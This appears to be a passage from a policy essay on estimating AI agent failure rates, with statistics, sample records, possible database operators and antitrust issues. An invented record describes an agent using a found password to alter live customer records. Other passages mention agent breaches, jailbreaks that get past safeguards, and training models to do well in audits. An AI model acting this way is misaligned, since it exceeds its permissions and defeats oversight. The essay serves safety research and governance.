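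The component boundary matters as much for AI systems as it does for pumps. Suppose an agent attempts 40 forbidden actions in a million tasks and a filter blocks 38. The model's failure rate is 40 per million tasks, the filter's probability of missing an action is 2 in 40, or 0.05, and the combined rate is 2 per million. A fault tree with a separate event for the filter should use the model's rate. An analyst who multiplied the combined rate by 0.05 would count the filter twice and get a result 20 times too low.

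The example also shows the value of near misses, which account for 38 of the 40 events. But experts disagree about whether companies should have to report them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. After OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

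The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, prefers voluntary reporting for most near misses. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad legal duties could overwhelm regulators with reports and discourage early warnings. But voluntary reporting makes failure rates hard to estimate, because the share of unreported events is unknown. A compromise would be to require automatic counts of all near misses but full written reports on only a few.

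Independent coders also need to look for failures that nobody reported. Suppose a developer's monitors find 30 failures in a million tasks, and coders find two more in a random sample of 10,000 of the remaining tasks. That implies about 200 missed failures, with a 95 percent range from 24 to 720. If the coders instead read 100,000 tasks and found 20 failures, the range would narrow to between about 120 and 310. AI models could do much of that reading, but a coder built on the same model as the agent might miss the same mistakes the agent missed.

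The rule for use could go in the EU's code of practice. The code already calls for developers to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define those methods.

### A sample record

In this invented example, a company asks an agent to repair a test copy of its billing software. The agent finds a password in a settings file and uses it to change live customer records.

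| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure type | Unauthorized action: used a password outside the task |
| Severity | 1: an engineer restored the records after 11 minutes |
| Model | Failed |
| Safeguard | Failed: the filter checked the command but not which database it would change |
| Human oversight | Worked, but only after the change |
| Configuration | Model 4.2, instructions 17, filter 9; file and database tools; permission to write |
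| Exposure that month | 800,000 tasks; 24 million tool calls; 50,000 tasks in which the agent could reach a live password |
| Same failure that month | 5 attempts, of which the filter blocked 3 |
| Source | Customer's report, matched to the developer's log |
| Coding | Both coders agreed on the type; a third settled the severity |
| Correction | Filter 10 checks the target database; later tasks count under a new configuration |

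The model's failure rate is 6.25 per million tasks, but 100 per million opportunities (tasks in which it could reach live passwords). A hospital whose agents had that access in every task would underestimate its failure rate 16-fold if it used the per-task figure.

Pan and colleagues recommend a log that connects each task to the information the agent retrieved, its tool calls, the permission checks and any human intervention. Developers can hide sensitive content as long as an investigator can still reconstruct the event. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to identify the agent responsible. Without them, it might be impossible to match a customer's report to a developer's log.

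### Many deployments but few models

A thousand companies that use the same model are not like a thousand independent power plants, because any fault in the model affects them all. A standard formula shows how little the extra deployments can add to an estimate of the industry average:

**equivalent independent deployments = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)**

Here *n* is the number of deployments of one model, and ρ is the share of the variation in failure rates that comes from differences between models. If ρ is 0.5, 200 deployments of one model count as about two independent ones. Five models with 200 deployments each count as about ten, and adding a million more deployments of each would still leave the total at about ten.

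The effect on a prior can be large. Suppose five developers' models have each done 10 million tasks, with 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 failures per 10,000 tasks. Each model has 200 deployments, which all share that model's failure rate. An analyst wants a prior for a sixth developer's model.

| Analyst's assumption | Median failures per 10,000 tasks | 5th to 95th percentile | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
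| All models share one rate | 3.1 | 3.06–3.14 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 independent deployments | 2.0 | 0.40–10 | 25 |
| Five independent models | 2.0 | 0.15–26 | 170 |

The last two rows assume that the failure rates follow a lognormal distribution:

**range = median × exp(± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*m*))**

Here *m* is the number of independent units (1,000 or 5), and *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the rates (0.98 or 1.10). The multiplier *t* rises from 1.65 to 2.13 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The distribution in the third row has such a long upper tail that its mean depends heavily on where the analyst cuts off the tail, as with the pipe-break estimates.

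Even the widest range may be too narrow, because developers train on much of the same text and adopt each other's methods. Five models may therefore provide less information than five independent designs would. Adding models from other developers would help more than adding older versions from the same ones.

Data from many deployments of one model can show precisely how its failure rate varies between settings such as hospitals and banks. The database should therefore publish a fairly narrow prior for a new deployment of a known model and a much wider one for a new model.

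Shared faults also make failures happen together. If 1,000 deployments each have a 0.001 chance of failing in a given month, the average is one failure a month. If the failures are independent, a month with more than five would be very rare. If every failure came from a fault shared by all the deployments, all 1,000 would fail at once about every 83 years, with no failures in between. The average is the same, but the consequences could be far worse. Records of failures from the same fault therefore need a common event number so that analysts can tell one shared fault from 1,000 separate failures.

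### Proposals and first steps

Several writers have suggested that AI companies learn from the nuclear industry's self-policing. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied industry bodies in nuclear power and aviation and concluded that voluntary bodies can also help make AI safer. Bhardwaj makes a similar case in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds considerable optimism among researchers who want to adapt nuclear safety rules to AI.

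INPO also shows the limits of voluntary membership. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join it. AI has a similar problem, since xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, according to an article in Lawfare.

The Forum has the most developed system for sharing safety information. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.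 This helps companies fix weaknesses, but the agreement's categories do not include counts of failures or of uses. Extending the agreement would be easier than starting from nothing, because the members already have a secure channel and agreed legal terms.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a US standards body in July 2026, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the joint effort on September 15.

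*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for US brokers under government supervision. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to start SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

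The AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to establish has planned functions that include setting rules for reporting safety incidents and accrediting auditors, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The reporting rules would be a natural place to require exposure counts. However, Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, leaving even fewer independent models for estimating the spread in failure rates.

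OpenAI has begun to publish more about its own failures. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the company's reporting framework and six incidents it disclosed in September. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* adds that such reports will appear regularly. Each report should also include the number of agent runs, so that readers can estimate failure rates.

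### Evaluators, auditors and possible operators

Outside evaluators now work inside two AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

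These arrangements resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that the NRC placed at least two staff at every plant after Three Mile Island. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing dedicated examiners inside AI companies in the same way. Embedded staff could do the database's independent coding. METR works at both companies, so it could also apply one set of definitions to their records.

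The White House accord of September 2026 could provide auditors to check the exposure counts. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Steinbock (2026) argues that the accord means little because nobody can enforce it (*Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*). The lack of enforcement is a serious weakness for a database because a company with a poor record could stop contributing.

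Four kinds of organization could run the database:

| Operator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Its members own the logs and know how to interpret them | Companies can stay out, and outsiders can't check the records |
| Regulator | It can require complete counts | Companies may be less candid if a report can lead to a penalty |
| Research institute | It has less commercial interest in the results | It cannot compel companies to provide data |
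| Insurer | It can charge more or refuse cover if records are poor | Insurance for catastrophic AI risks is hard to price, and competition can push premiums too low |

Many of the experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted a trusted third party outside government and industry. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. Participants also warned against letting one organization both advise a developer and audit it.

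In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues for a specialized insurer that would cover a few major AI developers against catastrophic risks. It would ideally be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and could inspect developers and adjust their premiums. But Trout expects such an insurer to form only if the government requires developers to buy cover. Insurers in other fields have also underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to hide information.

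The work could be divided as it is for nuclear plants, where INPO collects the equipment records, Idaho National Laboratory codes them and the NRC uses the results. For AI, an industry body could collect the logs, a research institute could code them, and a regulator could require full participation and check the counts. Insurers could use the published rates without controlling them. Dividing the work would cost more than using a single operator, but no organization would have to both protect companies' secrets and judge their performance.

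### Competition law

Data sharing between AI companies already carries legal risk. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

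The suit concerns the pace of development, not failure data. But the task counts needed to turn incidents into rates would be the most commercially sensitive part of the database, because they reveal how much business each company does. Rivals can learn little about an oil company's sales from the number of hours a pump runs, but an AI company's monthly task counts, divided by customer type, come close to a sales report.

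An independent operator could reduce the risk by keeping the counts to itself and publishing only older, combined figures. Combining figures may not be enough when few companies contribute. For example, if only two companies report on a type of task, each can subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's. For such small groups, the operator could publish only a rounded failure rate and a range, and let embedded evaluators check the underlying totals.

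As with OREDA's records, sharing the rates would be easier to defend than a joint decision based on them, such as an agreement to delay releases. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how, in the year before the announcement, the Forum worked with its members' lawyers and experts to define the agreement's scope.

In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better suited to a failure database because it could approve specific safeguards without protecting agreements on prices or release dates. But it would not stop private lawsuits, so companies would still take some legal risk.

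### Objections to AI failure rates

Nuclear PRAs generally leave out sabotage because an attacker, unlike a pump, looks for the moment when a failure would do the most harm. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, suggests separating accidents, security incidents and misuse, and treating misuse as a security incident if it gets past a hosted model's safeguards. A database could then record how much effort an attack takes instead of how often attacks happen.

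If skilled testers attack a safeguard for 500 hours without success, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate above about 0.006 per hour. At that rate, an attacker with 100 hours would still have a 45 percent chance of success. The estimate would no longer hold once someone published a new attack method. Testing can therefore measure attack resistance for a short time, but analysts would still have to judge how many attackers there are and what they want.

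Failure rates are even harder to calculate for open models, because users can run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The paper calls for independent incident reporting that covers such models. These reports could reveal new kinds of failure, but nobody would have a complete log of use from which to calculate a rate.

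There are no catastrophic AI failures to count, so PRA analysts would usually count smaller failures and calculate how they combine. In the earlier example, two forbidden actions per million tasks got past the filter, which would mean 2,000 a year over a billion tasks. If experts put the chance that any one of these leads to catastrophe between one in a billion and one in a million, the estimated frequency of catastrophe is between 0.000002 and 0.002 a year. The whole thousandfold range comes from the experts' estimates, so better failure data would hardly narrow it.

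The data would still help developers compare safeguards. A filter that misses half as many actions would halve this risk, if it also misses half as many of the most dangerous ones. But the total risk estimate would leave out any route to catastrophe that nobody had thought of. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that nuclear power, aviation and three other fields combine probabilities with fixed safety requirements. For AI, a fixed requirement might bar agents from certain systems no matter how low the agents' measured failure rate.

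Publishing failure data could also help attackers choose a target or a method. The database can avoid much of this danger by publishing industry-wide rates without developers' names or the details of each attack. Workshop participants suggested a tiered system in which trusted technical bodies see more than the public. Developers could learn about an unfixed flaw through the Forum's existing channel. The drawback, as with INPO's records, is that outsiders could not verify how coders had classified a failure.

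Developers could also try to make their rates look better by relabeling failures, adding easy tasks to the exposure count or training models to do well in audits. GovAI and several workshop participants favor safe harbors, which would protect companies that report problems in good faith. This protection would weaken the incentive to hide failures, but companies would still want low rates for marketing and insurance.

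A second source of reports offers a stronger check. McGregor points out that governments use AI so widely that they have their own reasons to record its failures. Suppose a developer reports 60 failures in a government department's work, the department reports 40, and 24 appear on both lists. If the two sources find failures independently, the total is about 60 × 40 ÷ 24, or 100. The lists contain 76 different failures, so both sources missed about 24. Obvious failures are likely to appear on both lists, which would make the true total higher than 100.

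The objections affect some parameters much more than others:

| Parameter | What the database could supply | What would remain a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts a forbidden action | Rate per opportunity for current models, with the spread between them | How much the next model will differ |
| Filter or human reviewer misses the action | Probability for known kinds of action | Performance on new kinds |
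| Copies of one model fail together | Share of events that affect several deployments | Chance of a fault that affects them all |
| Safeguard fails under attack | Hours of expert effort per success, valid until methods change | Effect of methods not yet discovered |
| Someone attempts serious misuse | Attempts that developers detect | Number, skill and aims of attackers |
| A serious failure becomes a catastrophe | Frequency of the earlier steps | Probability of the last step |
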